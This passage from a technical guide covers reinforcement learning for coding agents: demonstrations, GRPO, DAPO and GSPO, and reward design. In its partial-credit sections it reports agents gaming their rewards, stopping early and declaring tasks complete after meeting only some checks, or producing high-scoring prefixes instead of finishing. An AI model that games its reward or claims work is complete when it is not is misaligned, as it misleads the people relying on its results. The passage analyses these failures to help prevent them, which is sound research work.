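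These models started out far more capable than Qwen3-8B. The team says that the 30-billion-parameter model became much better at writing commands that run and at submitting its work, which suggests that it could already do much of the coding. Its 17-point gain therefore does not show that 752 trajectories would be enough for a model that still has to learn to code. The gains also depended on more than model size. GLM-4.7 gained under two points in Python, but with 924 trajectories in ArkTS, Huawei's language for phone apps, the share of its apps that compiled rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. A few hundred good demonstrations seem to help a capable model most in areas where it has had little practice.

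The wrong demonstrations can make a strong model worse. *daVinci-Agency* reports that fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on 66,000 SWE-smith trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut its score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.8% to 40.4%. Training on 239 of GLM-4.6's own long trajectories raised that score to 63.2%, and its Toolathlon score from 15.7% to 23.1%. But training on another 2,786 of its own trajectories, each covering a single pull request, lowered the SWE-bench Verified score to 16.6%. A drop this large looks more like the result of a fault in the data or its format than of a lack of long-range planning, which is the paper's explanation.

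### Which models can skip this stage

When Raoof and colleagues ran RL directly on Qwen3-8B, its average over three benchmarks rose from 2.7% to 3.6%, but its score on the SWE-bench sample fell from 5.3% to 1.0%. After light fine-tuning on SWE-smith demonstrations, the same model averaged 15.1%, and RL then raised that to 21.7%. Across seven benchmarks, fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations followed by RL on 5,000 tasks scored 27.9%, about the same as the 27.4% from fine-tuning on 100,000 demonstrations alone. They conclude that lightly fine-tuned models gain the most from RL. However, their main comparison doesn't include RL on a heavily fine-tuned model, so the evidence that fine-tuning should be light is weaker than the evidence that it should come before RL.

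RL can sometimes improve a model whose success rate starts near zero. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) started with Llama-3.1-8B, which almost never succeeded on WebShop or on SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Twenty steps of RL on WebShop raised its success rate there to 34.4%. On SciWorld, where tasks need longer plans, its success rate stayed near zero even after extensive RL. Fine-tuning that included expert demonstrations raised it to 18.0%, and RL then added another 20 percentage points.

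Stronger models can start RL directly. DeepSWE-Preview used no demonstrations and started RL at 23% on SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, if all tasks were equally hard, eight attempts at a task would include at least one success 88% of the time. Ivison and colleagues also trained Qwen 3.5 9B on terminal tasks without demonstrations first.

Tasks that are good for demonstrations are not necessarily good for RL. Among the 95 sources that Raoof and colleagues compared, a set of single-function Python exercises ranked 85th for demonstrations but first of eight for RL. SWE-smith ranked first for demonstrations and sixth of eight for RL.

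### Narrow and varied demonstrations before RL

The RIVER study, whose audit of training tasks appears in the previous section, also tested how the choice of demonstrations affects later RL. Yao and colleagues prepared Qwen3-8B in four ways:

- no demonstrations
- about 13,600 narrow trajectories, mainly from two sources, one on translating English into shell commands and the other on fixing bugs
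- about 13,600 varied trajectories, a random sample from a larger collection that included SWE-smith and other GitHub issues
- all 78,000 trajectories in that larger collection

They labeled the trajectories for 60 command-line skills. The narrow set had many examples of moving around the file system and writing files, but almost none of running Python, running tests or installing packages. The varied sample covered these skills about as well as the full collection, so comparing those two isolates the effect of quantity.

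All four models were then trained with RL on the same 3,500 or so audited tasks. Before RL, the models fine-tuned on 13,600 narrow or 13,600 varied demonstrations had similar average scores on four terminal benchmarks. After RL, the model that started from varied demonstrations was well ahead, and the one with no demonstrations scored lowest. Fine-tuning on all 78,000 demonstrations had raised the average from 5.7 for the untrained model to 12.5, which was the starting point for the full RIVER recipe.

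Yao and colleagues' explanation is that demonstrations teach individual skills, such as running a test suite, and RL mostly teaches the model when to use them. RL can therefore do little for a model that has never practised running tests, even if its benchmark score looks fine. In a separate experiment on unaudited tasks, RL from narrow demonstrations raised the training reward but lowered benchmark scores, apparently because the agent learned to stop early and collect partial credit. RL from the varied collection, with the same reward, raised benchmark scores.

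In the tests by Raoof and colleagues, SWE-smith, which went into the varied set, ranked first of the 95 sources, while the two main sources of the narrow set ranked 36th and 71st. Some of the gap after RL may therefore reflect better demonstrations rather than more varied ones. Either way, the score after fine-tuning did not predict which model would gain more from RL.

### What demonstrations cost elsewhere

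Liu and colleagues found a drawback to this preparation. They compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One had only the short RL run on WebShop, while the other had also been through SFT on trajectories from WebShop, SciWorld and ALFWorld, a game of household chores, but not from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Both then went through identical RL.

| RL on | Tested on | In the demonstrations? | Change without SFT | Change with SFT |
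|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4% to 15.0% | 38.3% to 34.0% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% to 10.8% | 21.9% to 17.0% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5% to 12.8% | 14.1% to 9.0% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5% to 14.0% | 14.1% to 9.8% |

Training on demonstrations first protected the model from forgetting the fields they covered during later RL on something else. In the field they left out, the fine-tuned model lost about a third of its accuracy, while the other model lost none. The ALFWorld and WebShop trajectories were the model's own attempts, including failures, so the protection did not depend on good examples. The evidence for the harm is weaker because it comes from one puzzle game, where both models started below 15% and the losses were about five points.

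This result and RIVER's are more consistent than they first seem, because in both studies the model did better where the demonstrations had covered what it would later need. The studies differ in how much ability the model had to lose. Qwen3-8B could do almost nothing at a terminal, so broad demonstrations almost only helped it, but a model that already works in many fields can lose ability in any field the demonstrations omit.

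### Choosing a starting point

A developer can mostly decide whether demonstrations are needed by running the untrained model about eight times on each of a sample of training tasks, in the harness that training will use. If the model solves most tasks at least once, RL can start directly, and demonstrations would probably add little and could lower accuracy in other fields. If it fails nearly every task all eight times, it needs demonstrations first. They should include running and testing code, and should cover every field in which the model has to stay competent. Training on demonstrations can probably stop once successes are common, since RL can improve the model from there.

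A capable model that fails only in one unfamiliar area, as GLM-4.7 did in ArkTS, may need just a few hundred carefully filtered trajectories from that area. If two sets of demonstrations lead to similar scores, a short RL run from each is a better way to choose between them. Most of the direct evidence for this rule comes from models with 8 billion parameters, so the cut-off for larger models is a guess that the eight trial runs can check.

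## The reinforcement learning loop, step by step

In 2025, Golubev and colleagues at Nebius, a cloud-computing company, trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters. The run raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11% to 39%. They published nearly every setting, so the run is a good one to follow from start to finish. Newer recipes have replaced some of its parts, mostly to cope with a different kind of model, but the loop has hardly changed.

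### Preparing the tasks and the model

The team filtered the 21,336 tasks in SWE-rebench down to 7,249. The model makes ten attempts at a task each time it comes up, whether the task is sound or faulty, so removing faulty tasks avoids wasted attempts.

They then ran the untrained model on tasks from this set, with the prime-number example in its prompt. They kept 6,548 successful attempts and fine-tuned the model on them in a single pass of 50 updates. This is rejection fine-tuning, and its main purpose was to teach the model to format its messages correctly. The untrained model often wrote a command in a form that the harness could not extract. At other times it sent several commands in one message, which leads to an error however good the plan is. In one printed example, the model plans sensibly how to reproduce a bug in the astronomy library astropy, but then creates a file, fills it and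 runs it in a single message.

After fine-tuning, the model worked without the example in its prompt.

### One pass through the loop

In the first of two RL stages, each iteration went as follows.

1. Pick 300 tasks.
2. Have the current model make 10 separate attempts at each task, with at most 40 turns and 65,000 tokens per attempt. Each agent works in its own container.
3. Run the tests on the final state of every attempt. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, minus a penalty for length.
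4. Compare each attempt with the other nine at the same task to get its advantage, and drop the attempts whose advantage is zero.
5. Update all of the model's weights on the remaining attempts, in batches of 128, and start again with the updated model.

Training cannot start until the slowest attempt has finished and the tests have run on it, so the GPUs are partly idle. A later section covers asynchronous sampling, which removes the wait.

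Each iteration produces 3,000 attempts, enough for about 23 updates with batches of 128. Golubev and colleagues report between 2 and 8 updates, which suggests that roughly two thirds or more of the attempts had an advantage of zero and contributed nothing to training.

### Computing the advantages

The comparison within a group comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for maths problems. The standard method before it, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a separate value model to predict how well an attempt is going. That model is usually about as large as the one in training, and its predictions are hard to make reliable on long tasks. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. For $G$ attempts at one task with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

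$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose 2 of 10 attempts pass and no length penalty applies. The mean reward is 0.2. The two passes lie 0.8 above it and the eight failures lie 0.2 below it, so the average squared distance is $(2 \times 0.64 + 8 \times 0.04)/10 = 0.16$ and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each pass gets an advantage of $0.8/0.4 = +2.0$, and each failure gets $-0.2/0.4 = -0.5$. The ten advantages add up to zero. Some programs divide by 9 instead of 10 for the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.90 and −0.47.

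Every token the model wrote in a passing attempt then gets +2.0, whether it belongs to the decisive edit or to a pointless search through the wrong folder. Every token it wrote in a failing attempt gets −0.5, including the sensible ones. Tool output gets no value, as in training on demonstrations. The method still works on average because pointless searches appear in both passing and failing attempts, so over many groups their positive and negative values roughly cancel, while habits that appear mostly in passing attempts are reinforced. Golubev and colleagues describe this way of assigning credit as noisy and inefficient for long attempts.

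The formula gives rare results more weight. If 1 attempt in 10 passes, the pass gets +3.0 and each failure gets −0.33. If 9 in 10 pass, each pass gets +0.33 and the failure gets −3.0. If all ten pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the attempts are wasted. If the model solves a task 10% of the time, all ten attempts fail 35% of the time. *DeepSeekMath* could reduce this waste by sampling 64 answers per question, but agentic attempts take far longer to produce than short maths answers, and the agentic recipes in this section use 8 to 16 attempts per task.

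Dividing by the standard deviation has a drawback when the grader is noisy. *Rufus-Air* describes a training stage for a web-search agent in which a language model judges the answers and gives partial credit for some. If 15 of 16 attempts tie and one scores higher, that one gets +3.75 whether the gap is a full point or 0.1, so a small error in the judge's score can count as much as a real solution. The Rufus-Air team therefore subtracted the mean without dividing. In two runs that differed only in this, the one without division scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions, and the one with division scored between 49.7 and 58.7. Division matters less with a strict pass-or-fail grader, because the gap between a pass and a failure is always 1.

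### The clipped objective

An advantage indicates which way to push a token's probability. How far to push it is a separate problem, because the run makes several updates on the same batch of attempts. After the first of these updates, the model is no longer quite the one that produced the attempts. GRPO handles this by maximizing

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t} L_{i,t}\Big],$$

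where each token that the model wrote contributes

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(w_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big), \qquad w_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's current weights, and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the weights that produced the attempts. In attempt $i$, the model wrote $n_i$ tokens, together called $y_i$, and $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th of them. The history $h_{i,t}$ is all the text before that token, including the instruction and the tool output. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, often 0.2. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over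 tasks and their groups of attempts.

If a token had a probability of 0.50 in one of the passing attempts above, raising it to 0.55 makes the ratio 1.1 and increases the token's term in the sum from 2.0 to 2.2. At a probability of 0.60, the ratio is 1.2 and the term is 2.4. Beyond that, the clipped value stays at 2.4, so the objective no longer rewards raising the probability. In a failing attempt, the objective pushes the same token's probability down until it reaches 0.40. If an update moves a token's probability the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped value, so the token still gets a full correction.

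On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so clipping mattered little there. It also penalized the model for drifting from a reference model, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Golubev and colleagues left this penalty out.

### What DAPO changes

The Nebius run used a modified version of GRPO from *DAPO* (2025), in which researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results on competition maths. Their plain GRPO run scored 30 on the 2024 AIME, an American maths contest, against 47 for DeepSeek's model of the same size. They made four changes to GRPO and dropped the KL penalty.

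**Looser clipping upward.** With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, one batch can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.012 at most. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Common choices can therefore become near-certain while rare ones barely move, and in the DAPO runs the sampled answers became almost identical. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.2 and raises the upper one to 0.28. Golubev and colleagues used 0.3 and later 0.26.

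**Skipping uninformative groups.** DAPO discards any group whose attempts all passed or all failed, then samples more tasks until the batch is full.

**Equal weight per token.** GRPO averages within each attempt before averaging across attempts, so a token in a 1,000-token attempt counts nine times as much as one in a 9,000-token attempt. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so each token counts the same. The DAPO paper reports that GRPO's averaging punishes gibberish and repetition in very long answers too little.

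**A gradual penalty for length.** DAPO applies no length penalty to answers of up to 16,384 tokens. Beyond that, it subtracts a penalty that rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. Golubev and colleagues measure length in turns, with a penalty threshold of 10 turns in both RL stages and a cap of 40 turns in the first stage and 80 in the second. With a length penalty, two passing attempts can earn different rewards, so a range of values replaces the earlier values of +2.0 and −0.5.

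The DAPO paper adds its changes one at a time. The first addition to the baseline is a simpler measure that excludes from training any answer cut off at the length limit.

| Added to the GRPO baseline, in this order | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| Ignoring cut-off answers | 36 |
| Looser clipping upward | 38 |
| Gradual length penalty | 41 |
| Equal weight per token | 42 |
| Skipping uninformative groups | 50 |

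Skipping uninformative groups contributed the most, although the order in which the changes were added may have affected how much each one contributed. The results are also from maths, and at least two of the choices look different for agents.

Training can either include or ignore attempts that hit a limit. Golubev and colleagues found that ignoring them was risky. Agents often ran over the limit because they were stuck repeating themselves, and leaving those attempts out removed the examples that would have taught the model to stop. Looping can then become more frequent during training. Mehta and colleagues also left out rollouts that a length limit had cut off, but their model improved on all six benchmarks and took fewer steps on the two where steps were counted. Their model was far stronger to begin with and may have looped less.

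The other is the equal weight per token. *Rufus-Air* went back to GRPO's averaging within each attempt because some of its search attempts run to 100,000 tokens and would otherwise dominate the update.

### The second stage and the results

When accuracy began to level off, Golubev and colleagues started a second stage that doubled the limits on each attempt, to 131,000 tokens and 80 turns. They also cut the task set from 7,249 tasks to 2,028, sampled 100 tasks per iteration instead of 300, and doubled the batch size to 256. The two stages together took more than 100 iterations on 128 Nvidia H200 GPUs.

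Pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11.4% before training to 20.5% after rejection fine-tuning, 35.7% after the first RL stage and 39.0% after the second. These results are from 2025, and the Rufus-Air model now scores far higher. The team also tested on two held-out parts of SWE-rebench, named after May and June.

| Test set | Measure | After the 65k stage | After the 131k stage |
|---|---|---|---|
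| SWE-bench Verified | pass@1 | 35.7% | 39.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | pass@10 | 54.6% | 58.4% |
| SWE-rebench, May | pass@1 | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| SWE-rebench, May | pass@10 | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| SWE-rebench, June | pass@1 | 31.2% | 31.7% |
| SWE-rebench, June | pass@10 | 53.7% | 53.7% |

On the held-out tasks, the second stage added almost nothing. The fall in May and the rise in June are both within the margins of error. The rounding of the scores implies that the May and June parts have only about 40 tasks each, so a real gain of three points could easily go undetected. But the extra gain on SWE-bench Verified may also be specific to that benchmark. The task set, batch size and clipping changed at the same time as the context length, so the longer context may not be the cause of that gain. The clearest change in the second stage was that attempts became longer and more of them ended with the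 agent submitting its work.

The first stage's gains held up better. The final model did about as well as DeepSeek-V3-0324, a much larger model, on all three sets in the same harness.

### Why mixture-of-experts models need something else

Qwen2.5-72B uses all its weights for every token. Most of the large open models that developers now train are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

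In mixture-of-experts models, changes in routing distort the ratio $w_{i,t}$. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers, about 10% of the experts activated for the same text changed after a single update. A token's probability can therefore change a lot even when the weights have hardly moved. With plain GRPO, training did not converge properly. When GRPO runs collapsed, they often could not be recovered by returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the clipping.

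Their remedy, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), replaces the separate ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole attempt, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i(\theta) = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n_i} w_{i,t}\Big)^{1/n_i}.$$

The objective then becomes the average over the group of $\min\big(s_i \hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)$. The advantages stay the same. The change fits the reward, because the grader scores whole attempts rather than individual tokens.

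Suppose a change of routing makes one token ten times as likely in a failing attempt of 10,000 tokens. GRPO's clipping does not limit this token's weight, because the advantage is negative and the minimum is therefore the unclipped value. The token counts ten times as much as one whose probability has not changed. In GSPO, the ratio for the whole attempt is $10^{1/10{,}000} \approx 1.0002$, and every token gets that weight.

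GSPO's ratio is an average, so its limits have to be far tighter than GRPO's. Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. GSPO discarded about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did and still learned faster.

*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) attributes the stability to this averaging, which would keep the ratio steady even if 10% of tokens switched experts. That is true only if the changes in token probabilities are small or mostly cancel. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens became twice as likely and nothing offset them, the ratio would be $2^{0.1} \approx 1.07$, far beyond the limit, and a passing attempt would drop out of the update. Zheng and colleagues expect the likelihood of a whole response to change little because the model remains a competent language model throughout.

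It is less clear which part of GSPO produces the benefit. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tests a version that still clips whole attempts but no longer multiplies by the ratio. On maths problems with the same model, its training curve mostly overlapped with that of ordinary GSPO. If that holds generally, the benefit comes from choosing which whole attempts to leave out. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that using one ratio for all tokens hides differences between them, and that the tight clipping limits can slow learning.

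Zheng and colleagues had earlier used another remedy, Routing Replay. It records the experts that handled each token and reuses them when computing the ratios. This made GRPO converge but required extra memory and communication. GSPO made Routing Replay unnecessary in their tests, which covered maths and competition programming but no agentic tasks.

### Updating a small part of the model

Golubev and colleagues updated all 72 billion weights, which is expensive because the trainer must store gradients and other data for each weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In place of a weight matrix $W$ the model uses

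$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, and the rank $r$ sets how thin they are. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning's accuracy in RL on maths problems, even at rank 1, once the learning rate was tuned separately for each method. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. LoRA also had to cover the model's feed-forward layers, because applying it only to the attention layers gave clearly worse results.

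The company's explanation is that RL gives a model very little information to store, because each pass or failure provides at most one bit. In one of its experiments, about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provided at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Demonstrations provide roughly a thousand times as much information per token as RL does, so a small LoRA can run out of capacity when trained on a very large set of them.

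The same calculation gives an even smaller total for an agentic run. Mehta and colleagues trained on about 13,800 attempts, though their partial-credit rewards carry somewhat more than one bit each. They used a rank-32 LoRA on the attention and feed-forward layers of Kimi K2.7 Code and raised its score on the DeepSWE benchmark from 31.0% to 43.4%. They trained the trillion-parameter model on 64 H200 GPUs, half as many as the Nebius run used for a 72-billion-parameter model.

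Those two runs differ in more than LoRA, and Mehta and colleagues did not train a fully updated model for comparison. The tests that directly compared the two methods all used maths problems with a single answer. The argument about information ought to carry over to agents, whose attempts are much longer but still earn one score each. However, it shows only that a small addition has enough capacity, not that it learns as quickly.

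### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Two programs run the same model during training. A sampling engine, in this case vLLM, generates the attempts quickly, and a separate trainer computes the updates. In principle, both give each token the same probability, but Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the probabilities can differ widely even when the weights are identical. For a few tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

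The clipped objective does not correct for this. In the usual set-up, the trainer recomputes the old probabilities itself, so the ratio $w_{i,t}$ does not include the probability with which the sampling engine chose the token. Yao, Liu and colleagues therefore use truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, and caps this ratio so that a few extreme tokens cannot dominate. Several open training libraries adopted the method within weeks, and *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that it keeps training stable even when the sampler runs a heavily compressed copy of the model.

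Nebius ran into a version of the problem by accident when it upgraded vLLM midway through training. The new version silently switched on two filters, top-k and min-p, that stop the model from choosing unlikely tokens. Benchmark scores rose at first, since the filters cut out some bad choices. After 5 to 10 iterations the model got worse, because the attempts now came from the filtered model while the objective assumed the unfiltered one. Performance recovered when the team switched the filters off.

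Filtering does not always ruin a run. Mehta and colleagues' model still improved when they sampled with a similar filter, which excludes the least likely tokens that make up the last 5% of probability. They also used truncated importance sampling, which may have corrected for some of the difference between the sampling and training probabilities.

Zheng and colleagues expect GSPO to reduce the problem, because small errors in individual tokens largely average out over an attempt, but they did not test this.

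### What recent open recipes use

Open recipes from 2026 have not settled on one algorithm. The table compares the Nebius run with two of them.

| Recipe | Model | Algorithm | Attempts per task | Protection against unreliable ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5-72B | DAPO | 10 | No filters when sampling |
| *Rufus-Air*, search stage, 2026 | GLM-4.5-Air, mixture of experts | GRPO without the division | 16 | Routing copied from the sampler |
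| Mehta and colleagues, 2026 | Kimi K2.7 Code, mixture of experts | GSPO with LoRA | 8 | Truncated importance sampling |

*ACLArena* (2026), a study of training agents on several kinds of task in sequence, uses GSPO throughout, citing unstable token ratios on long attempts. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to review scientific papers and answer reviews, uses GSPO because of shifts in routing.

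*Rufus-Air* is an exception. It uses GSPO for maths and competition programming but GRPO for all three of its agent stages. In those stages the trainer reuses the expert choices that the sampler made, a variant of Routing Replay. The general-agent and coding-agent stages also use DAPO's trick of skipping uninformative groups. So mixture-of-experts agents can be trained without GSPO, though it is a common choice. *Rufus-Air* reports that progress in its maths and reasoning stage depended more on filtering the tasks than on the choice of algorithm, which may well be true for agents too.

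### Signs of a failing run

Reward on the training tasks can keep rising while the model learns to exploit a grader, so it is a poor way to detect problems. Golubev and colleagues also ran the model throughout training on 50 fixed tasks from SWE-bench Verified, tracking pass@1, pass@10, the average number of turns and how many attempts ended with a submission. A rise in turns can be a good or bad sign. In their second stage it came with more submissions and better scores, but longer attempts with fewer submissions would suggest that the agent was repeating itself without making progress.

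Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, can fall or rise too much. In the DAPO team's first runs it fell quickly, and the attempts in some groups became nearly identical. As attempts become more alike, groups increasingly pass or fail together and the advantages vanish. In the Rufus-Air search stage, entropy rose from 0.72 to 1.12. A small KL penalty limited the rise to 0.94, and the score on held-out questions rose along with entropy. A gentle rise in entropy is therefore not a concern in itself, but a rise without improvement on held-out tasks is a bad sign.

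*Training inference mismatch*, a page in the documentation of the open training library swift, lists the numbers to log for detecting a mismatch between sampler and trainer. The average of the correction weights should stay close to 1. The effective sample size, which estimates how much of the batch still contributes after the correction, should also stay near 1, and it falls when a few tokens or attempts carry most of the weight. verl, another open library, keeps the probabilities from the sampler, the old model and the current model separate, so a developer can see which pair has diverged. If Nebius had logged the gap between vLLM and its trainer, it would probably have noticed the effect of the upgrade at once instead of 5 to 10 iterations later.

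Some apparent failures have nothing to do with the model. When a sandbox crashes and the system records a zero, the crash lowers the group's average and inflates the advantage of every pass. If 3 of the 8 failures in the worked example were crashes, then 2 of the 7 remaining attempts passed, and each pass should have had an advantage of about +1.6 instead of +2.0. Training on the crashed attempts would also have pushed the model away from whatever it was doing in them. *Rufus-Air* removes crashed attempts before computing advantages. Mehta and colleagues discard the whole group and sample another task, which wastes more attempts but keeps every group at full size.

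## Turning test results into a reward

A grader produces a list of passed and failed tests, but RL needs a single number for each attempt. The Nebius run gave 1 for passing every test and 0 for anything else, apart from a penalty for length. Other teams give partial credit, withhold credit when an attempt damages existing code, or reward good habits during the attempt. Because each attempt's advantage is relative to its group, changing the reward can change which attempts the model learns to imitate.

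### Pass or fail

An agent can't earn a pass/fail reward with half a solution. The drawback, as the previous section explained, is the silent groups whose attempts all end the same way. If each of $G$ independent attempts passes with probability $q$, they all pass with probability $q^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-q)^G$, so

$$P(\text{no signal}) = q^G + (1-q)^G.$$

With eight attempts, this is under 1% at $q=0.5$, 43% at $q=0.1$ and 66% at $q=0.05$. The formula is symmetric, so 43% of groups also give no signal on a task that the model solves 90% of the time. Sixteen attempts would lower the 43% to 19% but take twice the compute.

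Real runs waste more groups than the model's average pass rate suggests. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on repository tasks with eight attempts at each. The model solved about a quarter of SWE-bench Verified. If it had solved every training task at that rate, 90% of the groups would have contained both a pass and a failure. Only about 26 of the 64 groups in a batch did, probably because the tasks varied in difficulty. A model that solves half the tasks half the time and never solves the rest also averages 25%, but half of its groups are useless because every attempt fails.

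Their remedy, Prefix Sampling, keeps the pass/fail reward but changes where attempts start. When only one or two of the eight attempts pass, the system replays the opening steps of a successful one, and the model continues from there. When six or seven pass, it replays the opening steps of a failed one. It adjusts the length of the replayed part until about half the new attempts pass. Only what the model writes after the replayed steps counts towards the update. With Prefix Sampling, the 14-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary run's best score of 27.4% in 66 hours instead of 133, and went on to reach 29.5%. The method can't help with tasks that all eight attempts fail, because there is no successful opening to replay.

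*SWE-Master* (2026) describes a different failure of pass/fail rewards. Its agents kept writing and revising their own tests until they ran out of room, and never submitted a fix. These attempts scored zero, although 24.3% of them had already solved the issue. The average training reward fell and training eventually collapsed. When reward and submissions fall together, running the grader on the unsubmitted work shows whether the agent can't solve the tasks or solves them without submitting.

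### Partial credit

In their coding study, Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI gave credit for each check that an attempt passed, but only if it left existing behaviour intact:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all pass-to-pass tests pass}] \times \frac{\text{requested checks passed}}{\text{all requested checks}}.$$

The first factor, called a gate, is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25. One that satisfies all 12 but breaks 1 of 100 pass-to-pass tests scores 0.

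Suppose the model makes eight attempts at that task. They would get these advantages under three possible rewards:

| Attempts | Pass/fail | Partial credit, no gate | Partial credit with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passes all 12 checks and breaks nothing | +2.65 | +1.23 | +1.57 |
| One passes all 12 but breaks an existing test | −0.38 | +1.23 | −1.32 |
| Two pass 10 of the 12 | −0.38 | +0.74 | +1.08 |
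| Four pass 3 of the 12 | −0.38 | −0.98 | −0.60 |

Without the gate, the agent loses no reward for breaking an existing test, but with the gate, an attempt that does this ranks last. Both kinds of partial credit also reinforce the two unfinished attempts, which the pass/fail reward discourages. However, partial credit still ranks the attempts when none of them finishes, whereas a pass/fail reward would give them all zero. Mehta and colleagues trained only with the gated reward, so their results do not show how much it contributed.

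Reinforcing unfinished work can teach a model to stop early, as in the RIVER experiment that started from narrow demonstrations. Yao and colleagues used unfiltered TermiGen tasks, with a reward that gave equal weight to the share of checks passed and a bonus for passing them all. Scores rose on similar tasks but fell on outside ones, and the model's outputs got shorter. In its trajectories, the model satisfied some of the checks and then declared the task complete. The bonus was presumably meant to prevent this, but it has no effect in a group where no attempt passes every check. Each reward in that group is half the share of checks passed, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the half.

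Rising training scores and falling outside scores don't prove that a model is exploiting its reward. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained agents on one environment and tested them on others. In the RIVER case, the evidence for early stopping comes from the shorter outputs and the trajectories. Logging the share of attempts that pass every check, separately from the average reward, would reveal the problem sooner.

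Partial credit can also favour the easier part of a task. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model earned 0.5 for each of two requirements it met. When one requirement was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while a pass/fail reward let it learn both. In other cases with a similar gap in difficulty, the model learned both quickly with partial credit, while pass/fail training failed.

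The share of tests passed is also an imperfect measure of the share of work done. In one of Mehta and colleagues' examples, an agent got one of 20 requirements wrong and failed 16 of 137 tests, so it lost 12% of the credit for missing 5% of the requirements. *Beyond Binary* (2026) proposes weighting tests by difficulty, because if nearly every attempt passes most of the tests, the unweighted share differs little between attempts.

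Unreliable tests do more harm because of the gate. If each of 100 existing tests fails at random once in a thousand runs, about 10% of correct attempts score zero. Rerunning the failed tests would identify most of these cases, because random failures rarely repeat.

### Credit for progress and effort

Surge AI's *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 363 office tasks that combine tools such as spreadsheets, calendars and a browser. Before training, the model made four attempts at each task, and only 16.8% of the tasks had even one full pass. An early version of the training rewarded prefixes, the parts of a trajectory up to a given point. The model learned to produce prefixes that scored well instead of finishing the tasks, so the team went back to one reward for the whole attempt.

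The final reward was the share of criteria met, $r_g$, with an "effort floor" $e$ under attempts that met fewer than half:

$$r = \max(r_g, e), \qquad e = \min(0.30,\ 0.05\,n_{\text{calls}}) + 0.05\,[\text{ended normally}] + 0.05\,[\text{used several tools}].$$

Here $n_{\text{calls}}$ is the number of tool calls, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The floor can't exceed 0.40, so the reward for effort alone is always less than the reward for meeting half the criteria. With partial credit and the floor, 82.7% of the tasks had at least one attempt with a reward above zero.

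But the rewards within a group need to differ, and the floor removes some of the differences. An attempt that makes six calls, useful or not, uses several tools and ends normally gets 0.40 whether it met none of ten criteria or four of them. The team acknowledges that some of the model's later gains may come from attempting and finishing tasks more often, and it did not train a version without the floor for comparison.

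### Rewarding habits

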